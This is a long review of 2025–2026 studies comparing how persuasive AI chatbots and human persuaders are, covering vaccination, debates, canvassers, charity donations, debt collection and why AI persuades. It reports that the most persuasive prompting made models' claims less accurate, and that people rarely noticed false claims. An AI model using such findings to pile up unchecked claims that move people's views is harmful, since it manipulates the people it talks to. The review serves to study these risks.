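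Some weak evidence from personal questions points the other way. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue* (Chockkalingam, 2025), GPT-4 and human persuaders talked to people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to become vegan. GPT-4 was rated more persuasive and more empathetic, while the humans were rated better at finding out new things about the other person. These ratings don't measure whether people changed their minds.

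### Chatbots against a government leaflet

Public agencies and campaigns already have written material, and an AI that persuades better than an untrained stranger may not improve on it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had an eligible child who, as far as the parent knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer.

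Some parents spent at least three minutes reading their government's information about the vaccine. Others spent at least as long talking to a GPT-4o chatbot, which either wrote in its usual style or kept each message to three sentences. A control group saw nothing. The chatbots had an apparent advantage because the researchers told them each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, from 0 to 100.

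Sehgal and colleagues report that the government material raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the government material still had a detectable effect, of 0.17. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the control group.

The first two figures are too close to show that the leaflets were better than the usual chatbot. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups, and the team had to estimate the missing answers statistically. The trial does show that a short, tailored conversation had no clear advantage over a good leaflet.

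Chatbots have done better in other vaccine trials, but those trials were easier tests. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a government brochure. Parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they gave their answers in the same session. In a trial in Chinese schools, two weeks of access to a chatbot led more parents to book or obtain the vaccine, but the comparison group received nothing. Three minutes may also be too short for a conversation to be effective. The median chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted 14 minutes.

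### Why the average difference is close to zero

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with humans, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's lead would be half a point.

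The average is near zero even though the 12 comparisons include the victories of GPT-4 and Claude. An average near zero can come from ties or from wins and losses that cancel out. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments and the rest is chance, so AI was probably ahead in some settings and behind in others. The narrow interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and the result of a new experiment could easily fall outside it.

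The mix of studies also lowers the average. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. They include Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment, in which GPT-3's articles persuaded slightly fewer people than the originals. Two others measured how effective a message seemed to readers, not whether it changed their attitudes. A different selection of studies would have given a different average, so the 0.02 is weak evidence of how a current model would do in conversation.

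Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the AI model, the subject and the format explained why AI did better than people in some studies and worse in others. None made a significant difference on its own. Conversation favoured AI by only 0.05 standard deviations more than static messages did. When all three were included in one statistical model, they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and the difference between conversation and static messages grew to 0.49 standard deviations.

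The estimate grows tenfold when other factors enter the calculation. It is unstable because the 12 comparisons contain only seven different combinations of AI model, subject and format. The joint analysis fits six numbers to those seven combinations, so it would appear to explain almost any set of results well. One of the six numbers implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other features are equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it captures accidents of these particular studies.

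The effect of format is also hard to separate from the effects of AI model and subject. All the Claude comparisons were conversations, and all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparisons were static messages. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its static messages were stories about health. Separating format from subject requires assuming that health and politics differ by the same amount for GPT-4 as for the older models. More studies with the same overlaps would help only a little. A better test would keep the AI model and subject fixed and change only the format, with human persuaders in both formats.

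The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average leaves out GPT-5's results as an adviser. It also leaves out the AI's clear lead over crowd workers in the chats studied by Hackenburg and colleagues.

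## AI against debaters, canvassers and other trained persuaders

Beating an unprepared stranger is weak evidence of how an AI would do against a professional or competitive persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues sought the strongest human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, produced 18,978 conversations and involved 295 human persuaders, six AI models and a chatbot that discussed only neutral subjects.

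### The contestants and the rules

The team built its own website for the conversations and opened it for four hours a day, so that enough human persuaders would be online at once. The people being persuaded came from Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for paid studies. They earned about £12 an hour and, in the three experiments on political attitudes, could return to discuss other issues.

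Those three experiments covered ten British policy stances, and the persuader always argued in favour. Some usually appeal more to the left: returning museum objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, abolishing the two-child benefit cap and allowing more immigrants. Others usually appeal more to the right: keeping the monarchy, imposing tougher penalties on peaceful protesters who block roads, and protecting controversial speech at universities. The rest were legalising assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, raising the state pension age, and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. The wording of each stance included a drawback. For pensions, it was that more people in demanding jobs would have to work into their late 60s.

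The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. On the policy issues, the researchers told the AI persuaders to provide information, because that strategy had been the most effective in an earlier experiment.

The human persuaders belonged to five groups:

| Group | Who they were | Preparation and incentives |
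|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific users | No notice of the subject; £10 bonus for the top tenth |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | Practice in the tournament itself; cash prizes |
| Elite debaters | Competitive debaters, some of them world champions | Choice of issues, paid research time, about five practice chats; prizes of up to £1,000 |
| Coached debaters | Elite debaters who received extra training | A coaching tool built around their earlier conversations |
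| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | Issues seven days in advance; £140 an hour plus cash prizes |

*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, a 2026 essay by a former competitive debater, reports that there were 56 debaters, including four world champions and eleven continental champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes over a career.

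### Who changed more minds

The AI moved people by about 12.9 points on average, more than any of the human groups did. The table gives the results for three of them:

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8.8 points | 4.1 points |

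The debaters had about two thirds of the AI's effect and the canvassers a little over half. The canvassers' modest result is surprising given their experience, but they were used to raising money, and these conversations were typed arguments about policy. The canvassers were also in a separate experiment from the other groups, so comparing each group with the AI is safer than comparing the human groups with each other.

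A group average could hide a few brilliant individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each human persuader separately. None of the resulting 318 estimates was above the AI's. (There are more estimates than people, probably because some debaters have one from before the coaching and one from after it.)

This result is less decisive than it looks. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or roughly 18 for each of the 56 debaters. An average of 18 conversations is so imprecise that luck alone should have put some debaters above the AI, even if none was really better. None did, which suggests that the estimates come from a statistical model that pulls each person's result towards the group average, as the study's main analysis does. Such a model reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide a rare person who is as persuasive as the AI. The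 analysis is good evidence that nobody in the study was far better than the AI, but weaker evidence that nobody was as good.

The coached debaters still lost to the AI when it could write freely, but they tied with a version that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length. The coaching tool had let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

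*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with another professional benchmark, standard campaign advertisements, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, whereas earlier research had found language models no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently the strongest model in the British experiments.

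An advertisement is in one respect easier for AI to outperform than a debater, because it cannot respond to the viewer. But campaigns spend much of their money on advertisements, so the comparison is relevant to how they might use AI.

### Raising money for charity

Getting people to give something up is harder than changing their stated opinions, and canvassers do it professionally. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm, to raise money for Save the Children. The researchers chose the charity to suit the canvassers, since the team AppcoUK provided had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors from 2016 to 2023.

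After chatting for a median of ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about a neutral subject. People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. Claude persuaded a larger share of people to give something, and those who gave also gave more on average.

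Earlier work suggested that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act, so for this task the researchers changed Claude's instructions and told it to concentrate on what an individual donation achieves in practice. Afterwards, people rated their partners on seven possible reasons for giving, such as whether the conversation had stirred their emotions or helped them make a concrete plan to donate. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, though it had been told to use only one.

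Those ratings are weak evidence of how Claude raised the money. Someone who has just decided to donate may view the whole conversation favorably, and a good overall impression would raise all seven scores together.

The stakes were also very low, as the researchers acknowledge, because donors were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received. In AppcoUK's earlier fundraising for the charity, the average donor gave about £36, and the skills that raise that much might not help much with a spare pound. The result shows that the AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, but not that it would hold for a large or regular donation, or for a vote.

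### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was ten months for people in the first two experiments, five months for those in the canvassers' policy experiment, and four and a half months for those in the charity experiment.

Most of the persuasion had worn off. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When people in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

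The AI kept about 15% of its original effect and the humans about 5%, but these percentages are uncertain because the researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, and people who answer an invitation months later may differ from those who ignore it. Because there was only one follow-up, it is also unclear whether the effects faded over a few weeks or over most of a year. If they last for weeks, a campaign could still benefit by reaching people shortly before an election.

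The near disappearance of the human effect is a little unexpected, because the researchers cite field experiments in which canvassers who talked to people in person durably changed their political attitudes. The difference may come from the medium, the kind of conversation or the issues, but the follow-up cannot show which. It also did not test whether repeated conversations with an AI renew the effect or make it build up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

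### Whether the contest was fair to the humans

One objection to these comparisons is that the AI had better information about what persuades people. Its instructions drew on earlier measurements of which strategy changed the most minds, while the debaters' practice chats gave them no feedback on how far they had moved anyone. The tournament winners learned only whether they had reached the next round. The coaching experiment largely resolves this objection, because the debaters then saw their results and the AI's alternatives and still lost.

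The ban on pasting was a more serious handicap. Hackenburg and colleagues needed it to keep out AI-written text, but they accept that it may have slowed the humans down. They did not test how the debaters would do with a file of prepared answers.

The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI, which makes speed and length look especially important. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* concludes that the results are mixed and depend mostly on what counts as a fair comparison. The unrestricted AI is the right opponent for predicting real text conversations, because nobody who uses an AI to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. The tie is more useful for judging who argues better with the same number of words.

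In the live matching, people assigned to a human sometimes waited longer or found nobody free, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that neither problem changed the AI's lead. They also found no sign that human persuaders tired, even though many held several conversations in a row.

The restriction to text is harder to dismiss. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, and debaters are trained to speak. The researchers accept that people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more, but they cite two results that make them doubt the difference is large. In one study, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another, adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

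Neither of those studies compared a human with an AI. They suggest that video and good listening add little for a human persuader, but speech could still narrow the gap by preventing an AI from delivering a long, detailed answer in a few seconds, since a spoken conversation can only go as fast as people talk. The text results are therefore a poor guide to how large the AI's lead would be in speech, or whether it would have one.

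Hackenburg and colleagues also concede that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to someone the listener already knows and trusts.

Finally, the study paid people to take part in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers say such sustained attention would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. People were paid whether they talked to the AI or a human, so payment probably inflated the size of the effects more than the AI's lead. But it also meant canvassers didn't have to get strangers to stop and talk, a part of the job they may be especially good at.

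Outside researchers can recalculate the results from published data, but they can read only the 24 conversations that the team published as examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work, does not allow the other transcripts to be shared, partly because someone could use them, paired with the results, to train more persuasive AI.

### Debates judged by an audience

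In a formal debate, the speakers try to persuade an audience instead of each other, and the judges may reward a good performance even if it does not change their own views.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing who the debaters were. The AI won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants by average score.

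A 51.2% share is about even. With five ratings for each of 100 debates, it would be 256 of 500 judgments, only six more than half. The AI scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most questions of substance, including how convincing it was and how good its evidence and ideas were.

Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own views before and after reading. The raters' views tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the AI or the human. A better performance may have changed their minds, or they may have given the win to whichever side they had come to agree with.

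The even result is compatible with the AI's clear lead in the British chats. Llama 3.1 is much older than most of the models used in those chats, and a debate with fixed turns gives an AI less chance to adapt to one listener's doubts. Because both the model and the format differ, it is unclear from these two studies which matters more.

The best-known debate between a human and an AI came before chatbots such as ChatGPT. IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to hold a live spoken debate with a champion. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe how it worked:

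1. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the topic.
2. It added general arguments from a collection that people had written or edited, such as the risk that a ban will create a black market.
3. It predicted what the opponent might say, turned the opponent's speech into text, and looked for matches that it could rebut.
4. It removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme, and assembled them into a speech from a template.

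In February 2019 Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, before an audience of about 800. It argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

Natarajan won the debate. According to *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Slonim and colleagues point out that the scoring favoured Natarajan, because the AI could win over at most 21% of the audience and Natarajan could win over 87%. This explains why the AI had little to gain, but not why its side lost 17 points. A human defending such a popular policy might also have lost support once the audience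 heard a good case against it.

One debate is very little evidence. The year before, Project Debater had won one debate and almost tied another, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Slonim and colleagues also tested the system on 78 topics. Readers who did not know where the speeches came from rated its opening speeches close to those of human experts, but significantly lower. The team concluded that humans still prevailed in debate.

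The 2019 audience also voted on which side had done more to enrich their knowledge, and 58% chose the AI while 20% chose Natarajan. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, written by a former debater, argues that Natarajan used fewer facts but framed them better and tied them more closely to the question. Project Debater could find plenty of information but was worse at turning it into a case, whereas current language models can do both.

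### Debt collection by phone

All of these contests took place in experiments or exhibitions, where the audience had little to lose. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to press people to repay overdue loans. The humans did clearly better.

The AI was much simpler than a current chatbot. It followed a script, sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and answered accordingly. Its voice was easy to recognise as synthetic. The data cover loans that became overdue between April 2021 and December 2022, and their repayments until the end of 2023.

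Part of the evidence comes from the lender's 300-yuan (about $42) cutoff for assigning callers. AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts with principal at or below the cutoff, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment there probably comes from the callers. The AI had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after about a month, and about 5 points less after a year. Most debts just above the cutoff also began with an AI, so these figures measure the effect of never handing a borrower over to a human.

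That comparison has a weakness, because the humans called two to four times as often for the first 25 days. The lender also ran a cleaner test, a randomised experiment with larger debts. AI callers handled half of the cases until the fifth day, and humans handled the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had recovered 12 points less. Humans then took over the AI's cases, and the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30.

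The remaining 0.8 points hardly shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that a first call from a machine may make borrowers less willing to cooperate in the long run. After a first call from a less effective human, by contrast, borrowers made up most of the lost repayments within days.

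Even in the randomised experiment, humans called nearly one more time a day than the AI, so the researchers looked separately at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average. With the AI, they were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who did promise were less likely to keep a promise made to the AI.

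The most important difference between this task and the text experiments may be that this one involves promises. Someone who changes an answer about the pension age gives up nothing, while a borrower has to pay and may feel ashamed of refusing. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel fewer moral duties towards machines and are less bothered by behaving badly in front of them. The gap after a year was also largest among borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably needed more than a reminder.

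AI callers have done better with a more attractive request. In a 2019 study by Luo and others, described by Choi and colleagues, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did, as long as they did not say at the start that they were an AI. Speaking by phone therefore does not by itself explain why the debt collectors' AI failed.

It is unclear how much of the failure would remain with a current model. The lender upgraded its AI callers five times, mainly so that they would recognise and understand speech better. The most successful upgrade added 3 percentage points to the amount recovered by the fifth day, a quarter of the 12-point gap. Better conversation might close much of the rest, but it would help less if borrowers break promises to an AI because they know it is a machine.

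## Why AI persuades more in conversation

An AI writes more and faster than a human persuader, makes more factual claims, may sound more confident, and can use any information it has about the other person. The best-supported explanation for its advantage in changing opinions is the amount of information it can deliver.

### Speed and length

In the first experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues' expert study, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words. For the second experiment, the researchers added an AI constrained to roughly a debater's pace and length. They instructed it to write short messages, and its replies arrived after an average of 92 seconds.

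The delay was easy to set, but the models followed word limits only loosely, and some wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore steered each model's average length. Every day they gave it a new target:

l_t = (E − p_t M_t) / (1 − p_t)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p_t is the share of the planned data collected by day t, and M_t is the model's average length so far. The result, l_t, is the length the remaining messages need for the final average to equal E.

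Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, and the researchers have collected 40% of the data at an average of 60 words. Those messages contribute 0.4 × 60 = 24 words to the final average. The remaining 60% must contribute the other 27, so the next target is 27 / 0.6 = 45 words.

The constrained AI averaged 55 words per message, and the coached debaters averaged 59. With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. Software assigned people to the two versions at random, so this difference is strong evidence that the limits made the AI less persuasive.

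It's less clear which limit mattered, because the researchers changed speed and length together. Long, instant replies might persuade partly by leaving people little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to fade faster. Yet months later the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

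The tie also slightly understates how persuasive the debaters were. Their conversations averaged 4.7 exchanges, compared with 6.4 for the constrained AI. Multiplying exchanges by message length gives about 280 words per conversation for the debaters and 350 for the AI, so the debaters were as persuasive as the AI with about a fifth fewer words.

### The number of claims

Longer messages leave room for more facts. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether true or false. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

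The limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. The limits therefore seem to have reduced how informative people found the AI more than how pleasant they found it to talk to.

Across 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

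Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI was still more persuasive than humans after controlling for the number of claims. The remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. When the analysis excluded the constrained AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). When it included the constrained AI, they were 1.4 points more persuasive (0.1 less to 3.0 more).

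This correlation across 13 conditions suggests that making more claims increases persuasion, but it does not prove it, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The conditions with more claims also had longer messages and may have had better arguments. Averaging hundreds of conversations into one point per condition also hides most of the variation between people, which makes a high R² easier to get. However, when the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

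The coached debaters fit the pattern less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They still tied with a constrained AI that made about 12 claims and should have won if only the number mattered. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used each one more effectively.

Accurate claims alone predicted persuasion (R² = 0.75) less well than all claims did, so false claims seem to persuade people too. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

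It is unclear why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot separate these possibilities.

### Prompts, training and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, looked at what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In it, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The study included no human persuaders, so it gives only indirect evidence about why AI is more persuasive than people.

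GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word static message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive. An earlier, much smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. The gains may not come from the back-and-forth itself, because a conversation of several exchanges can also hold much more information than 200 words.

The researchers then varied the models' instructions, training and access to personal data:

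| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same selection method, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The team trained a separate model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, then used it to choose between replies. This made the small open model Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Later training by developers can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

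Of the eight instructions the researchers tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values or to use deep canvassing, a method based on non-judgmental conversation, worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that led the model to make more claims also tended to make it more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

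This is better evidence than the 13 conditions in the expert study, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But telling a model to use facts may also change its tone and how it structures its arguments. Other things probably matter too, since claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75% among models that developers had trained themselves.

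The most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts, compared with 78% when they did not.

The models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from falsehoods. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Such a small increase makes this a weak test, but across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

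Newer models may make even more claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the levers study's persuasion prompt on 60 of the same issues, and their 2026 chatbot averaged 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the levers study. They consider the newer model the most obvious explanation, though other differences between the studies could have contributed.

### What happens without the facts

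*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) directly tested whether content matters by having GPT-4 argue with and without evidence and reasoning. GPT-4 talked with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. The standard version lowered their belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8 points. That version relied more on stories, metaphors and appeals to the harm that conspiracy beliefs do.

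Because assignment to these versions was random, the difference is good evidence that content causes much of the effect. It does not show the effect of facts alone, since the instructions ruled out reasoning as well.

Another version halved the AI's output, from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and reduced its claims from about 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, with no sign that the shorter version was weaker. The constrained AI in the expert study was less persuasive by 4.2 points, but its claims fell by about two thirds, from 37 to 12, while the shorter version's fell by only a third. On the same logarithmic curve, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, too little for Costello and colleagues' experiment to detect reliably.

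The topic may also matter. People who believe a conspiracy theory often have particular reasons for it, and a good answer to those reasons could persuade them more than a long list of other facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of warmth and personalisation in chatbots, also found that longer answers did not predict more persuasion. This is weak evidence because answer length changed along with the features the study was testing.

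A second experiment by Costello and colleagues, using GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after a chat on an unrelated subject. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from giving a relevant answer, and the back-and-forth may add a little.

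### Confident wording

An AI might also persuade by sounding certain. Liu and colleagues explored this in their quiz experiment by counting words that express doubt, such as "maybe", and words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely". Words of certainty made up a larger share of Claude's text than of the human persuaders' text, and persuaders with a larger share were more successful.

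When the researchers analysed five features of the text together, these words were the only feature that explained a statistically significant part of Claude's lead, about 1.4 of 7.9 percentage points. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise (−1.4 to 10.9) to be statistically significant. The analysis therefore does not show that confidence matters more than length.

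Other results make it unlikely that confidence explains AI's persuasiveness in general. DeepSeek used words expressing certainty more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the expert study, the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive, and adjusting for confident wording did not reduce its lead. Confidence may help more in a quiz, where people are trying to judge whether their partner knows the answer, than in an argument about policy.

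### Personal data

Many people worry that an AI could use personal data to find the argument that works best on each person. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues could not settle whether it can, because GPT-4's gain from such data was not statistically significant after their correction.

The levers study was large enough to estimate the effect of personalisation more precisely. Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. The researchers put people's initial views in the model's instructions and also trained models on data such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point in any experiment, so personal data explains little of AI's persuasive effect.

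### Logic, emotion and personal stories

AI and humans also tend to argue differently. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations based on questions from Reddit and compared the AI's replies with popular human replies to the same posts. When not told to persuade, the AI appealed to logic in 68.9% of its replies, compared with 22.6% of human replies. Humans relied more on negative emotion and personal experience.

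When the researchers told the AI to be persuasive, it appealed to logic even more often, in 77.4% of replies. It also became much less likely to encourage the user to reflect.

These figures describe style. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. An AI also played the users, and other Reddit users had upvoted the human replies, but upvoted replies may not be the most persuasive.

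In the expert study, the AI's lead did not depend on which approach the human persuaders said they had taken. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. The AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied on facts. Even humans who argue from facts make far fewer claims than an AI does.

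### Opinions and actions

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

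In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised the signing rate by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the other instructions. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the other strategies raised it by 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2.

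Facts about the issue therefore did get people to sign, but no more effectively than other approaches. One likely reason is that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition but gained signatures mostly among people who did. For people who already agree, a prompt to act may matter more than another reason to agree.

Across the eight strategies, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible. In the same experiment, the correlation between how much people said they had learned and how far their attitudes moved was 0.85, while the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.16.

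The donation result in the expert study is compatible with these findings. Claude raised over three times as much as the canvassers while giving facts about what a donation achieves. The petition experiment treated that strategy separately from giving facts about the issue, and it produced more signatures. But the donation experiment did not test Claude with other instructions or at human speed, so it cannot show how much the facts contributed. Claude's largest leads in people's ratings were for helping them form a plan (15.0 points) and drawing them into gradually larger commitments (12.6). Its lead for giving information about a donation's impact was smaller (10.3).

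### What this means for disclosure

If people change their opinions mainly because of what an AI writes, telling them that an AI wrote it should have less effect. The label doesn't change the facts and arguments, and it doesn't help people spot false claims they would otherwise have missed.

Trust in the source has some influence on persuasion. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But even among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average), the AI reduced these beliefs by 10.7 points.

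A disclosure might reduce persuasion more if it gave people a reason to doubt the content itself. That could explain why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label made no measurable difference, while revealing the chatbot's persuasive instructions cut its effect roughly in half. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people only that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, though the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a few points in the AI's effect.

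## Labelling written messages as AI-generated

An AI label discloses that a message is AI-generated without changing the text. It could make the message more or less persuasive, or have no effect.

Most people would expect a message to be less persuasive when it is labelled as AI-generated. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output less than a person's, even when both are equally good, algorithm aversion. Readers who have seen a chatbot invent facts also have good reason to doubt what another one writes. And some messages depend on the writer meaning them. An apology is partly evidence that someone felt sorry and took the trouble to say so, and it loses that value if an AI wrote it.

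A label might instead help, because some readers think of computers as neutral and well informed, and AI companies advertise their models' expert knowledge.

The label might also have no effect if readers respond mainly to the argument. But an average effect of zero would not prove that readers ignore the label, because some readers' distrust could cancel out others' deference.

### The same policy message under three labels

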